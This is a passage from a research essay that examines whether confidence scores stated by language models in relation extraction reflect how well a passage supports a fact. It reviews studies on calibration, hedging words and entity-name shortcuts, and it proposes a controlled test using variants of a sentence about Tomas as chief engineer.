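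Calibration training had nevertheless lowered the average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116. A model can lower its ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking each answer. An extractor trained the same way might learn how often it identifies people's jobs correctly, then give the same confidence score to "Orla is chief engineer" and "Tomas is chief engineer".

When Yang and colleagues replaced the original model's reasoning, its confidence score changed noticeably about four times in five, so their description of confidence as "largely trajectory-independent" overstates their results for that model. Yoon and colleagues also found that removing a text model's reasoning made its confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked extracted triples far better than chance, which would be hard to achieve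 if the score did not depend on the triple.

These findings can be reconciled if the score depends on the answer but measures something other than its correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence in four models was a better predictor of whether they would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. If extraction works this way, high scores on returned triples are unsurprising, because the model has already committed to a triple by returning it.

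### Words such as "certainly" and "possibly"

A model might also react more to a sentence's tone than to its meaning. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) took statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", made alternative versions with other countries, and computed confidence from the probability the model gave each version. They then inserted "certainly" or "possibly" into all the versions.

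The word "possibly" usually reduced overconfidence, as its meaning would suggest. But "certainly" also reduced it in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, and phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that" had weaker and less consistent effects. These results are a reason to test hedged sentences in extraction, but they don't show how hedging would affect a stated score, because the models were recalling facts from training and their confidence came from token probabilities.

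Extreme certainty may have a separate effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested how models handle statements of what a speaker believes. Accuracy stayed at 73% or more when the speaker claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident. When the speaker claimed to be 100% confident, accuracy fell by between 18% and 48% for false claims, depending on the model, and hardly changed for true ones.

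### What a decisive test would need

None of the experiments on suggestibility, reasoning or certainty words involved extraction. The closest evidence from extraction is older and concerns trained systems. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) reports that on TACRED, a standard benchmark, a model could often predict the right relation from the two names alone, with the rest of the sentence removed. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) corrects for this by comparing each prediction with the one the model makes when it sees only the names. The same comparison would work for confidence, because a score that stays the same without the passage can't be measuring how well the passage supports the fact.

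A fuller test would keep the triple (Tomas, chief engineer of, Hexel Labs) fixed and change only the second sentence of the passage.

| Second sentence | Score if it follows the text's support | Score if it follows mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother Tomas is its chief engineer. | High | High |
| Her brother Tomas may be its chief engineer. | Lower | High |
| Her brother Tomas has met its chief engineer. | Low | High |
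| Her brother Tomas was never its chief engineer. | Low | High |
| (deleted) | Low | Low |

The model should score the triple in every version, including those where it would normally leave the triple out. It should answer separately whether the passage supports the triple and whether the triple is true. Repeating the test with famous and invented companies would show whether scores for unsupported claims rise when the model has less training data about the company, as the suggestibility explanation predicts. Replacing Tomas with Orla in the triple but not in the passage would show whether the score depends on the triple at all.

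The test also needs more passages and stronger models. With 45 targets, the standard error of DeepSeek's 26.7% is about seven percentage points; with 400 targets, it would be about two. Qian didn't run the added-sentence tests on GPT-6.1-Sol because of the cost, so we don't know whether a flagship model would make the same mistakes.

Token probabilities would help explain any failure, but the services Qian used removed them. Researchers could run open models themselves and record the probability of a "yes" answer to each question alongside the stated confidence. If that probability fell for the hedged sentence while the stated confidence stayed at 0.90, the weaker support would have affected the model's answer probabilities but not the number it stated, and the token probability would be the better score. If neither changed, the user would need a different checker.
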